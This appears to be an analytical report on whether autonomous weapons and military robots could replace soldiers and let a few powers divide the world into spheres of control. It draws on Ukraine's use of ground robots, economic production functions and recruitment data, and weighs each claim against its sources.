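# The gradual replacement of soldiers by autonomous weapons and the possible division of the world into spheres of control

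## The scenario, step by step, and its terms

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human decisions after a person activates it. Armies have had simple ones for decades. They have also given a growing share of soldiers' work, from scouting and bombing to supply, to remotely controlled machines. If both developments continued long enough, a state could in principle fight a war without needing many of its people to take part. This would be new, because rulers have always needed soldiers, who cost money, die, desert and sometimes refuse orders.

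In the scenario, autonomous weapons replace soldiers until military power no longer depends on people willing to fight, and a few states come to control most of the world's territory, each in its own zone. George Orwell described a similar division of the world among a few armed blocs in 1945, with the atomic bomb as the cause. The cause proposed here is slower and more ordinary. The scenario can come about without a coup or a runaway machine if generals and ministers keep making purchases that look sensible at the time.

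In recent years, writers on AI risk have proposed several gradual scenarios as alternatives to older accounts in which AI systems seize power suddenly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. The scenario in which machine armies divide the world also depends on this assumption. If autonomous weapons stopped improving while they still needed large crews and infantry beside them, the scenario would not get past its early steps.

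### Five claims

The scenario breaks down into a chain:

1. Machines replace soldiers, so that armies get the same results with fewer and fewer people.
2. Military power comes to rest on industry and software, and the number and spirit of the people a state can put in uniform count for less.
3. Force becomes cheaper to use, above all in the lives of the side using it.
4. Distant territory becomes easier to take, hold or dominate.
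5. A few powers divide the world.

Each claim can fail separately, and the later ones do not follow from the replacement of soldiers alone. If robots take over the infantry's work in every rich army, land may be no easier to take than before where both sides of a border have them. If force becomes very cheap, the result could be constant skirmishing in which nobody gains ground.

The probability that all five claims hold is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of each later claim given that the earlier ones hold. If each of these probabilities were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.6, it would be about 0.08. This is only the probability of reaching the division by this route, and a division could also happen without autonomous weapons. For example, Britain and Russia each claimed a zone of Persia in 1907, backed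 by armies of ordinary soldiers.

None of the works cited here describes the whole scenario. The political scientist Erik Gartzke covers the most steps in *Blood and robots* (2019). He argues that automation makes military power depend mainly on factories, makes the use of force more frequent but less decisive, and may make occupation cheaper. He does not predict that a few powers will divide up the world. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states lose a reason to serve their citizens once they stop needing them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the army that such a state might have.

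Gartzke's reasoning also implies that the scenario's claim about industry, if true, removes one of the old motives for taking territory. If factories make a state strong, land matters less as a source of strength, and he expects the winner of a war between robot armies to capture or destroy the loser's industry rather than its farmland. The scenario then needs another motive, and Gartzke mentions two that could survive: plundering resources and denying assets to competitors.

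### Machines and the people behind them

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person steers and fires from a distance, such as the American Predator and Reaper aircraft. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous. It flies over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on their source without a person approving the specific target. An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a ground robot, remotely operated or autonomous, that carries supplies, evacuates the wounded, lays mines or fights. Germany used an early UGV in the Second World War, the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle that carried an explosive charge to a tank or bunker by remote control.

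The distinction matters because remotely operated and autonomous weapons support different steps in the scenario. A Reaper crew sits out of danger, so remote operation already lets a government use force while risking fewer of its own people's lives. But the crew still needs training and pay, and its members can refuse to fire. A government that moved all its pilots from cockpits to desks would protect them but still depend on them. To end that dependence, it would need large numbers of autonomous weapons, and even then it would depend on the people who build, repair and program them, unless machines took over that work too.

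Counting robots is a poor way to measure the replacement of soldiers, because a robot can be a substitute for soldiers or a complement to them. A substitute does soldiers' work, so the same military result needs fewer people. If a remotely controlled vehicle patrols a border and two operators replace ten guards, the patrol needs eight fewer people. A complement, such as a platoon's portable radio, makes soldiers more effective but is of little use without them. Many weapons are partly both. Gartzke's example is the tank, which can do the work of soldiers, although tanks and infantry fight better together. If most military robots turn out to be complements, armies will become deadlier but still need many soldiers.

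Amodei describes an extreme case of replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of the technology his own company builds. In it he imagines a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). A powerful AI would control the drones locally, and an even more powerful one would coordinate them across the world.

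Amodei's chief worry about such weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises as too few "fingers on the button". In later remarks reported in Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he said that soldiers obey orders but can question or refuse unlawful ones, whereas one leader might in theory command ten million drones. According to The Decoder, he thinks the weapons have legitimate uses in a democracy's defence and does not want democracies to renounce them altogether.

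The passage is best read as a thought experiment. Ten million drones would be a very large arsenal, but "billions" is at least a hundred times more and would take an industry on the scale of mobile phones. The numbers illustrate an army with no humans who could refuse orders, and are not reliable estimates of what a state could build or keep in the air. A single swarm coordinated worldwide also fits a world with one dominant power better than a world divided among several.

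### Cheaper force and distant land

The balance of power is the distribution of military strength among states and the restraint it puts on each of them. A state that fears a neighbour can build more weapons or look for allies. The Anglo-Russian bargain over Persia is an example of looking for allies. It ended the two empires' rivalry in Central Asia and let them work together against a rising Germany.

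If military strength depended more on industry and software and less on the number of soldiers, the balance of power between states would change. A populous state with few factories would lose power, and a small state with good factories might gain it. The shift may be limited, though, because states would still need engineers and skilled workers, and a state short of them cannot easily get more. Nuclear weapons would also continue to deter attack, even if robots replaced infantry.

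Two states in a dispute can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, since both would lose something by fighting. Theorists of war call the set of such settlements the bargaining range. The range narrows as the expected losses shrink, but it does not vanish as long as war involves some loss. A robot army therefore gives a state more freedom to attack, but not necessarily a good reason to.

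An attacker may seek conquest or coercion. Conquest means taking territory, property or people by force, without the owner's consent. Coercion means using threats or harm to make another party choose to comply. In Gartzke's illustration, a mugger who demands a wallet is coercing his victim, even if he hurts him, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. A mugger who knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets is engaged in conquest on a small scale. Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990. The bombing of Iraq in 1991 was coercion while Saddam Hussein could still decide whether to withdraw, but the bombing alone did not make him do so.

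The claim about distant territory covers both coercion and occupation, and machines may help with one and not the other. Drones that can destroy a power station a thousand kilometres away are a means of coercion. They do not check papers at a crossroads or find out who is hiding weapons in a village, which is how an occupying army spends much of its time. A state's usable military power also falls the farther it operates from home. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. For the scenario to work, machines have to reduce this loss for the attacker by more than they strengthen the defender.

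Autonomous weapons would also have to make conquest worthwhile. Gartzke writes that ancient Rome with modern weapons might have conquered all of Eurasia, but that a Rome with the industry to make those weapons would have found trade more attractive. Such incentives can change. He also thinks that high labour costs helped to end European colonial rule, and cheap patrolling machines would lower those costs.

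### Influence and control

A sphere of influence is a region where one great power limits the choices of formally independent states and keeps rival powers out. In *Spheres of influence in a multipolar world*, Latham (2022) writes that the great power has more control over these states than the leader of an alliance has over its allies, but less than a colonial ruler has over a colony. The Western Hemisphere was such a region for the United States in the nineteenth century, although no treaty established it as one.

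The scenario ends in spheres of control, which are stronger than spheres of influence. A sphere of control, as this report uses the term, is a region where one power can impose its decisions, by force or through its grip on essential systems, even when the local government refuses. Cuba broke with Washington after its 1959 revolution and suffered heavily for it, but kept its new government, which showed the limit of American influence. Hungary was in a Soviet sphere of control. When it tried to leave the Soviet bloc in 1956, Soviet troops removed its government. A power that could switch off a neighbour's communications or disable the software in its weapons might get the same obedience without sending troops across the border.

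Van Jackson (2019), in *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics*, defines a sphere as a set of practices, control and exclusion, rather than a separate category between alliance and empire. These practices can occur within an empire, an alliance or any other unequal relation between states. On his account, the useful question about any region is how much of each practice goes on there. This suits the scenario better than fixed categories do, because machines could affect the two practices differently. Surveillance and cheap patrols might strengthen a power's control over a weak neighbour. Exclusion depends on what the other great powers can do, and they may be harder to keep out if they have the same machines.

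Spheres also have causes unrelated to autonomous weapons. Walt (2026), in *What Spheres of Influence Are—and Aren’t*, treats them as an inevitable result of international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and as an imperfect remedy for the competition it causes. He wrote during a renewed argument over American actions in Venezuela and the Trump administration's efforts to take over Greenland. If spheres harden in the coming decades, that alone will not show that autonomous weapons were responsible.

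### Three other outcomes

Most of the steps could occur and still lead to one dominant power, if a single state's lead in industry and software grew too large for its rivals to overcome by arming or by combining against it. The nearest precedent is the period after the Cold War, when, in Latham's account, there was a single worldwide sphere under the United States. Latham holds that the number of spheres follows the distribution of power, with several spheres when there are several great powers and two during the Cold War. He dates the return of several competing powers to the 2010s, so even a lead of that size lasted only about two decades.

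Replacing soldiers with machines would instead produce a world of many well-defended states if the machines favored defenders over attackers and were cheap enough for small countries to buy or build. A country of five million people could then threaten an invader with unacceptable losses, which it could seldom do when armies needed hundreds of thousands of men. But if its drones relied on a great power's satellites and software, it would be well defended only as long as that power let it use them.

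The remaining possibility is little change. Military robots might mostly keep supplementing soldiers, or they might replace a great many while nuclear weapons, trade and the difficulty of ruling unwilling people keep borders roughly where they are. Outcomes can also vary by region, since the Baltic, the Sahel and the South China Sea differ in terrain, wealth and the number of great powers that can reach them.

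## How much of soldiers' work machines do now

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of the claim that machines replace soldiers. Ukraine is short of men and has gone further than any other country in using robots on the ground as well as in the air. By late 2026, its ground robots were carrying a large share of supplies, and many of the wounded, over the last kilometres between the rear and the front line. But people steered nearly all of these robots remotely, and infantry still had to take the ground and hold most of it.

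### Scouting and strike

Small aerial drones now do much of the scouting that foot patrols and forward observers used to do. They are remotely operated and can watch a stretch of front day and night, which no patrol could. They have also made every other job near the front more dangerous. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes a battlefield on which the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the line.

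Drones also do a growing part of the killing. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed that aerial drones hit 77,000 targets in October 2025, according to UNN's *In October, our aerial unmanned systems hit 77,000 enemy targets* (2025). The President of Ukraine has claimed more than 356,000 hits in a year for the Unmanned Systems Forces alone, a separate branch set up in 2024. Both numbers are Ukraine's own, and a hit does not always destroy the target.

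Strike drones take over work from artillery and mortar crews, but each usually needs its own pilot, so they free up fewer soldiers than one might expect from their number. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which the pilot flies using video from an onboard camera. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), an analysis for the US Army, describes software that guides a drone over the last stretch to its target with little human help. Such a drone is autonomous in the sense used here only if the software also picks the target.

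### Supply and evacuation

Ground robots mostly do transport work. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion dedicated to them, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Trucks have to stop well short of the front, so supplies continue by pickup, then by motorcycle and finally on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. An infantryman can carry about 20 kilograms over a distance and a supply robot 200 to 600, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*, so one successful run can save ten or more trips on foot.

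Robots have taken over much of the supply work from soldiers, at least in the units that use them most. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month in January 2026. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* puts the robots' share of all supply work at 80 percent in that brigade and 90 percent in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Heavy aerial drones bring some of the foremost positions almost all their food, water and ammunition.

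The same brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot drove about 12 kilometres each way to collect a wounded soldier whom commanders thought no ordinary vehicle could reach. An FPV drone hit the robot and the operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. In another case, Russian forces had trapped a man near their positions for 33 days, and the Ukrainians lost six robots before a seventh brought him out. Robots keep stretcher teams out of danger, but they do not yet work well as ambulances. The trip near Pokrovsk took 12 hours, and many wounded people would die in that time.

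Evacuations also make up a small share of robot runs. The Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, made about 20,000 runs in its first year and brought out just over 600 wounded, or one for every 33 runs. Those totals come from its commander, Andrii Biletskyi. He also claims that his corps operates half of the army's ground robots, according to Censor.NET's *Biletskyi: Every second UGV in Ukrainian army operates in 3rd Corps*. Much of the published evidence therefore describes a single corps that is unusually keen on robots.

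Supply robots reduce the number of people in danger more than they reduce the size of the army. RAND argues that because people still steer the robots, total personnel needs do not fall drastically. Ukrainian brigades also need people for repairs and keep workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions.

The widely repeated figure that robots have cut Ukrainian casualties by up to 30 percent may be a forecast. Modern War Institute, citing the General Staff, reports it as a reduction that has already happened. Bidochko describes what is probably the same figure as an estimate from a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use of robots could achieve in the units they support.

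### How far to trust the mission counts

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots. Scripps News (2026) reported more than 9,000 in March 2026, up from fewer than 3,000 five months earlier. By October the count had passed 31,000, or about a thousand a day, as 24tv.ua's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) shows in its list of the year's figures:

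| Month of 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, and earn points to spend on equipment in an online market, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The points give units a reason to record every run and to split one load into two runs, so part of the rise in recorded missions may reflect better record-keeping or smaller loads.

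Official numbers have sometimes differed. Meta-Defense's *Ukraine launches procurement of 25,000 UGV ground robots by mid-2026* (2026) gives two totals for the first quarter, 21,500 and about 24,500. The monthly figures add up to the higher one, which comes from Delta.

The spread of robots to new units explains most of the early growth in missions. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 167 in March and 230 in May, while the average number of missions per unit went from about 64 to 54 and then 61. Growth slowed in the autumn, from 26 percent in August to 10 percent in October.

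Independent evidence supports the general picture but not the exact totals. BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Using Unmanned Ground Robots That Could Change Warfare* quotes Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, as saying that Ukraine uses ground robots "disproportionately" for resupply. Russian sources also confirm that armed robots attack. NEWS.ru's *В США заговорили о «революции» на поле боя из-за роботов* reports the Russian defence ministry's claim that its paratroopers beat off a counterattack by robots with machine guns in the Zaporizhzhia region. The ministry had little reason to invent the robots, though it did have reason to exaggerate its success.

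### The assault at Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only machines in the first wave. Some drones watched from above while others dropped munitions or dived on the defenders. Ground robots drove forward with machine guns or explosives. *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* (Mak, Matviienko and Lastovyria, 2025) is the most detailed account and draws on interviews with the brigade's officers. The officers described an attack by about 30 drones, including half a dozen ground robots, with dozens more drones on watch. Each had its own pilot. The attack took an hour or two, and infantry rushed in and secured the position as soon as the ground robots had finished.

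Nearly everything known about the attack comes from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relayed a brigade spokesperson's claim. Hnidyi, who visited the brigade for Reuters, wrote that the agency could not verify it. Boyer, who relies on press articles, counts more than 50 uncrewed systems and says that two were lost in the mud and none to Russian fire. Mak and colleagues mention one robot stuck in the mud, which the brigade later recovered. The accounts agree that soldiers had to follow the machines to hold the ground the machines had taken.

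The attack did not save much labour either. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, but that is still about three people for each attacking drone. The robots took over the approach and the first contact with the enemy, where an infantry assault loses many of its soldiers. They complemented infantry in the overall task of taking ground.

Some later attacks have gone further. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described an operation in which Russian soldiers surrendered a position to drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present. RAND calls it a milestone but warns against overinterpreting it, since robots on wheels or tracks cannot climb, jump or wade as infantry can. In July a robot boat carried an armed ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea, and the ground robot rolled ashore and opened fire. Commandos who raided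 the spit in 2024 had done more, destroying equipment there before withdrawing.

### Operation Vivaldi

In September 2026, the Third Army Corps revealed Operation Vivaldi, an offensive north of Lyman in the Donetsk region. It shows more clearly than Lyptsi how robots and infantry divide the work in a large attack.

Heavy bomber drones carried explosive ground robots about ten kilometres behind the Russian lines and released them. Artillery and aerial drones hit command posts, supply points and river crossings, while air defence and electronic warfare units kept Russian drones from detecting the approaching attack. Ground robots and drones then went ahead of the infantry, which took the villages. *For first time, Ukrainian forces have conducted ground assault behind enemy lines* quotes the corps's explanation: "Wars are won by the infantry, but we are protecting our infantry".

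Robots came closest to replacing soldiers in clearing mines. Near the village of Shandryholove, they cleared 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, and no sapper was hurt. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says the job would have taken two companies of sappers a week, and that robots remove about 60 percent of the anti-personnel mines in its area. LB.ua's *Третій армійський корпус першим в світі застосував НРК-розміновувачі у наступі* (2026) reports both claims and adds that one robot crew can lay mines along up to 200 metres of ground in a day. The Zmiy, a Ukrainian demining robot, costs about $20,000 and clears 7,000 square metres a day, according to Modern War Institute.

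The published territorial gains are modest. Biletskyi said his troops had brought 125 square kilometres under control, but only 50 of these were retaken from Russian occupation, according to Mediafax's *Operațiunea Vivaldi. În premieră mondială, armata ucraineană a trimis roboți de luptă*. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) credits the robots with about 15,700 missions and 3,300 tons of cargo. That is an average of about 210 kilograms per mission, so the robots mostly hauled cargo, even in an offensive famous for its attack robots.

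It is hard to tell how much the robots contributed to the success, because the corps had also reorganised its command beforehand, kept the plan secret and blinded the enemy's drones. The strategist Mick Ryan (2026) sees Vivaldi as integrating robots into combined arms (the coordinated use of infantry, artillery, engineers and other forces) rather than replacing it.

### Holding a position

In the summer of 2025, one robot armed with a heavy machine gun guarded a contested road junction for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). An operator fired the gun from a distance, while drones overhead watched for Russian troops and reported their positions. The robot did work that would otherwise have needed infantry in the line of fire. People still had to operate the robot and the drones, though they could work in shifts, and the robot had only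 one junction to watch.

A fixed border is easier to guard by machine. In 2003, South Korea began developing the SGR-A1 sentry gun for the demilitarised zone bordering North Korea. Samsung Techwin and Korea University built prototypes by 2006, at about $200,000 each. The gun detects people with cameras, asks them for an access code and can sound an alarm or shoot. Its design could be simple because it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, a rule that would not work in an occupied town.

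Sources have disagreed for years about whether the SGR-A1 is autonomous. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a mode in which it fires automatically, but a Samsung Techwin spokesperson said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically. The number in service is secret. Two decades after the prototypes, South Korea still keeps a large conscript army, so the guns have at most reduced the number of guards on one of the easiest borders for a machine to watch.

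### Command, and the operators who remain

Officers still command, with help from software. Delta shows them the positions and missions of their robots on a shared picture of the battlefield. Officers in the Third Army Corps told Bidochko that ground robots had reduced paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out an order without waiting for approval. Software that complements officers in this way gives armies a reason to want good officers.

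The head of the robot maker Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most machines sold as autonomous follow a preset route or avoid simple obstacles, while a person makes the important decisions. Each additional drone generally needs another operator.

Remote control is also a weakness in battle. Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that Russian drones can reach, and a robot with a top speed of about 15 kilometres an hour may need hours of unbroken contact. Units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relay drones and the American satellite network Starlink. Enemies can jam radio, shellfire can cut a cable, and Starlink's service to Ukraine faltered in autumn 2026. A robot that loses its video link may get stuck in a crater.

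These failures give armies a strong reason to automate driving. A robot that could finish its route after losing contact would survive more often, and one person could supervise several. Armies would then need far fewer operators, without giving any machine the decision to kill. Supply could therefore become largely autonomous well before fighting does.

### Costs, losses and orders

The average ground robot costs the Ukrainian military about $30,000, or $50,000 with a heavy machine gun, according to TechRadar. BGR reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots cost about $22,000 each. The robots are very cheap compared with armoured vehicles, and the army treats them as expendable.

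TechRadar reports that 10 to 15 percent of deployed robots are lost in battle, and that many are later repaired, but gives no period. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, said that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. Over a year that would be roughly 700 to 1,800 robots, worth $22 million to $55 million at the average price. If that rate were typical, an annual supply of 50,000 robots would only replace the losses of about 27 to 68 brigades.

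Zelenskyy told his defence ministry and General Staff to supply 50,000 ground robots in 2026 (Kizilov, 2026, *Zelenskyy orders supply of 50,000 ground robotic systems to military in 2026*). That figure is a supply target, not the number of robots at the front. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 in 2025 and 2,000 in 2024. The ministry planned to contract the first 25,000 by the end of June, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*. By early May it had signed contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias (about $250 million), which would buy some 8,000 robots at the average price.

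### Forecasts and what became of them

In March 2026 Biletskyi predicted that technology could take up to 30 percent of infantrymen off the line of contact that year, and up to 80 percent in the near future (Novyny.LIVE, *Білецький пояснив, чому цьогоріч можна прибрати 30% піхоти*). In April he set his corps a target of one third for the year. He thought armed robots might eventually replace up to half the infantry, but ruled out replacing all of it (Novyny.LIVE, *Заміна піхоти на роботів*).

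By mid-November there was no good evidence that the corps had reached its target. The published results of Vivaldi give missions, tons and square kilometres, but not how many infantrymen left the line. RealClearDefense was still describing the replacement of 30 percent as a plan. The government evidently did not expect robots to solve its infantry problem soon. Interfax-Ukraine's *Білецький* reports that it announced new infantry contracts in June with average pay of about $7,000 a month, and hoped to recruit foreigners for half of the infantry.

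The 80 percent forecast would also require more robots than Ukraine has ordered for 2026. Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics told Kirichenko that replacing most front-line positions would take roughly 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. That is three to four times the 2026 order, and many of the robots ordered will be used for supply. She works for a robotics company and may have reason to give a high estimate, but even half that number would exceed the order. Biletskyi's forecast also concerns soldiers at the line of contact, so it could count soldiers as replaced when they leave the trenches to operate robots, even though they remain in the army.

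Some older forecasts overestimated how quickly machines would take over soldiers' work, and others underestimated it. In 2000 the US Congress set the goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles should be uncrewed by 2015. By that deadline the military had no fleet of uncrewed fighting vehicles, and Future Combat Systems, a major army modernisation programme, had already collapsed. Most of the robots American troops did have were small ones for dealing with bombs. In Afghanistan in 2013, the Marine who later wrote *Networked for War* spent nearly forty minutes moving one down a shallow ravine because none of its four cameras showed him what was under its tracks.

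Ryan predicted in 2018 that ground forces would employ tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. Ukraine's deliveries in 2025 and orders for 2026 put it at or near that scale about 25 years early. Congress, by contrast, had been far too optimistic. The difference came largely from the kind of machine, since Congress wanted uncrewed combat vehicles and Ukraine bought cheap carriers that could do a simple, urgently needed job.

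In 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that robots could make up as much as a third of the US military in ten to fifteen years. The military could reach that share by adding robots, with little change in the number of soldiers.

### Russia, China and the United States

Russia has a serious ground-robot programme but uses robots much less than Ukraine. Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, with confirmed combat use for at least 20. Russian forces have also packed old tanks with explosives and sent them forward by remote control. A Khartiia spokesman told Hnidyi that any advantage in this war lasts a few weeks or months before the enemy adopts the same technology. Ukraine may therefore lead more because it badly needs robots than because Russia is unable to build them.

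China is harder to judge because it has fought no recent war in which outsiders could see how its uncrewed ground vehicles perform. Its army displayed four-legged robots and other such vehicles at the Beijing parade in September 2025. Chinese military thinkers regard uncrewed systems as part of an "undeniable trend", and China wants to link small drones to its tanks through AI, according to Boyer. These are statements of intent and don't show how many ground robots Chinese units could use in a war.

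The United States is trying again after earlier failures. In April 2026 its army asked companies for robots that could supply an infantry platoon and carry at least two wounded at a time, with the option of driving themselves, as UNIAN's *США копируют украинскую стратегию войны* (2026) reports. The army has also set up an organisation, Mission Autonomy, to buy and connect such systems quickly. In November, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) noted that many American models were still more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine was buying.

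## Why states replace soldiers, and what slows them

Armies were replacing soldiers with machines long before Ukraine bought robots. Gartzke compares an army to a factory, which combines labour (soldiers) and capital (weapons and other equipment) to produce security. Technology determines the cheapest mix. Tanks, artillery and aircraft let armies put fewer people in the line of fire, but they came nowhere close to replacing soldiers entirely, because combat requires an enormous number of judgements and for most of history only people on the battlefield could make them.

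Remote control loosened this limit by letting the person who makes the judgements work from somewhere else. Autonomous weapons would remove it if software could make those judgements well enough. Armies will not necessarily automate the simplest jobs first. Gartzke points out that factory robots took over repetitive, precise tasks, while people kept many unskilled jobs because their labour was cheaper than a machine. An army might likewise automate missile defence long before it automates house searches.

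### How well machines can stand in for soldiers

Economists describe such exchanges with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A common one, the constant-elasticity function, can illustrate what the scenario requires:

M = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here M is military power, K is the number of machines, L is the number of soldiers and a is the weight given to machines. The exponent r, which cannot exceed 1, expresses how well machines and soldiers can replace each other. In an invented example, a is 0.5 and an army has 100 machines and 100 soldiers, which gives it a power of 100. The table shows how many machines the army needs to keep its power at 100 as soldiers leave.

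| Soldiers | Machines needed if r = 0.5 | Machines needed if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 129 | 150 |
| 50 | 167 | no number is enough |
| 25 | 225 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 400 | no number is enough |

When r is 0.5, power stays at 100 as long as √K + √L equals 20. With 50 soldiers, √L is about 7.07, so √K has to be about 12.93, which means about 167 machines. With no soldiers, the army needs 400 machines. When r is −1, the formula becomes M = 2KL/(K + L). An army with 50 soldiers and 1,000 machines then has a power of about 95, and adding more machines brings its power closer to 100 without reaching it.

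The scenario requires r to be above zero, because at zero or below an army without soldiers has no power, however many machines it owns. Even at 0.5, a government might not replace every soldier. Replacing the first 50 soldiers takes 67 extra machines, or about 1.3 per soldier, while replacing the last 50 takes another 233, or about 4.7 per soldier. A government watching its budget would stop when the machines needed to replace one more soldier cost more than the soldier.

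A state would also have to pay the people who run the machines. If every four machines needed one operator or mechanic, an army that replaced 100 soldiers with 400 machines would still employ 100 people. The assault at Lyptsi needed far more people per machine than that.

Economists have estimated such functions from real data. *The military production function* (Hildebrandt, 1999) gives one example from the Vietnam War and another from a computer model that links the number of maintenance staff to how many sorties aircraft can fly. The estimate most relevant to the scenario is in *Capital-Labour Substitution in UK Armed Forces* (MacDonald, 2006). It is of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far the mix of personnel and other inputs shifts when their relative cost changes. In the formula above, this elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so it is 2 when r is 0.5 and 0.5 when r is −1.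 MacDonald used data on military wages that an earlier study had lacked, and found that the elasticity was probably "some small positive number", much lower than previous estimates.

Any elasticity below 1 makes r negative, so this result counts against the scenario. But it describes forces whose tanks, ships and aircraft all needed crews, so buying more of them created work for soldiers. Autonomous weapons could change that relationship, and the scenario depends on that change. Nobody can yet estimate r for an army that has large numbers of them.

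### Too few recruits

Ukraine has the most urgent reason to replace soldiers. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. Military Times' *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports these figures and analysts' estimates that the army was 300,000 people short. The average soldier at the front was 43 to 45 years old, and in some sectors at most 12 fighters held five to ten kilometres of line. When a commander has no soldier to put in a position, even a poor robot can be worth having.

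Russia has been under less pressure than Ukraine to replace soldiers. President Zelenskyy said in 2025 that Russia was recruiting 40,000 to 45,000 troops a month and Ukraine 25,000 to 27,000, though Ukrainian intelligence data suggest 30,000 to 35,000 for Russia. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that Russia has surplus labour because it is willing to mobilise people, but struggles to get advanced microelectronics. It may therefore use soldiers for tasks that Ukraine would give to machines.

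This surplus may be thin. Western intelligence estimates put Russian losses at 30,000 to 35,000 people a month, according to Money.bg's *Армия от роботи дава нови сили на Украйна във войната на изтощение* (2026). That equals the lower recruitment estimate, although some of the wounded return to duty. If recruitment faltered, Russia would have much the same reason as Ukraine to buy robots.

Governments at peace come under pressure more slowly, as populations shrink or too few people volunteer. China's population may shrink by 250 million by 2050 and its workforce by at least a quarter, while Germany is struggling to recruit enough volunteers to reach its target of 260,000 soldiers. These figures come from Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI partnerships at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus, and are cited on Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.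 He argues that demography is making fighting machines necessary for China, Russia and Germany.

A shortage of recruits does not force China or Germany to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. China would still have more than a billion people in 2050, and its armed forces now number only about two million, so a smaller workforce would make soldiers more expensive but not impossible to find. Germany is short of volunteers, but it could raise pay or bring back conscription. South Korea has less room because it already conscripts most of its young men and has one of the world's lowest birth rates.

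### The wish to avoid casualties

Robots can save lives at a price almost any government would pay. Money.bg reports that in 164 assault missions by one unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, robots did work that would otherwise have needed 2,300 soldiers, half of whom the army would have expected to be killed or wounded. That is about seven casualties avoided per mission. Even if each mission used up five robots at $30,000 apiece, avoiding one casualty would cost about $21,000. This estimate depends on what would have happened in attacks that never took place, so the true number of casualties avoided could be much lower, but the robots would be a bad purchase only if it were far lower.

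The history of armoured vehicles offers only weak support for the idea that democracies will replace soldiers fastest because voters can punish leaders for casualties. *The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) studied why some armies relied more on vehicles than others between 1979 and 2001, using the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers in 153 countries. According to *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022), this research traces mechanisation mainly to the threats a country faced, its recent experience of war and the spread of practices from other armies, and not to its political institutions. Richer countries also mechanised more.

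Governments that failed in war responded differently depending on where they had fought. *The new defense budget may change less than you think* (Saunders and Sechser, 2014) explains that countries that had recently failed to defeat insurgents on their own soil had fewer vehicles per soldier than other countries, while those that had failed against insurgents abroad had slightly more. A government with rebels at home knows it may have to fight them again, and that kind of war needs many soldiers. A government that has failed abroad can decide never to fight such a war again and buy equipment for the wars it would rather fight. Saunders and Sechser saw this pattern in the 2014 American plan to shrink the army after Iraq and Afghanistan.

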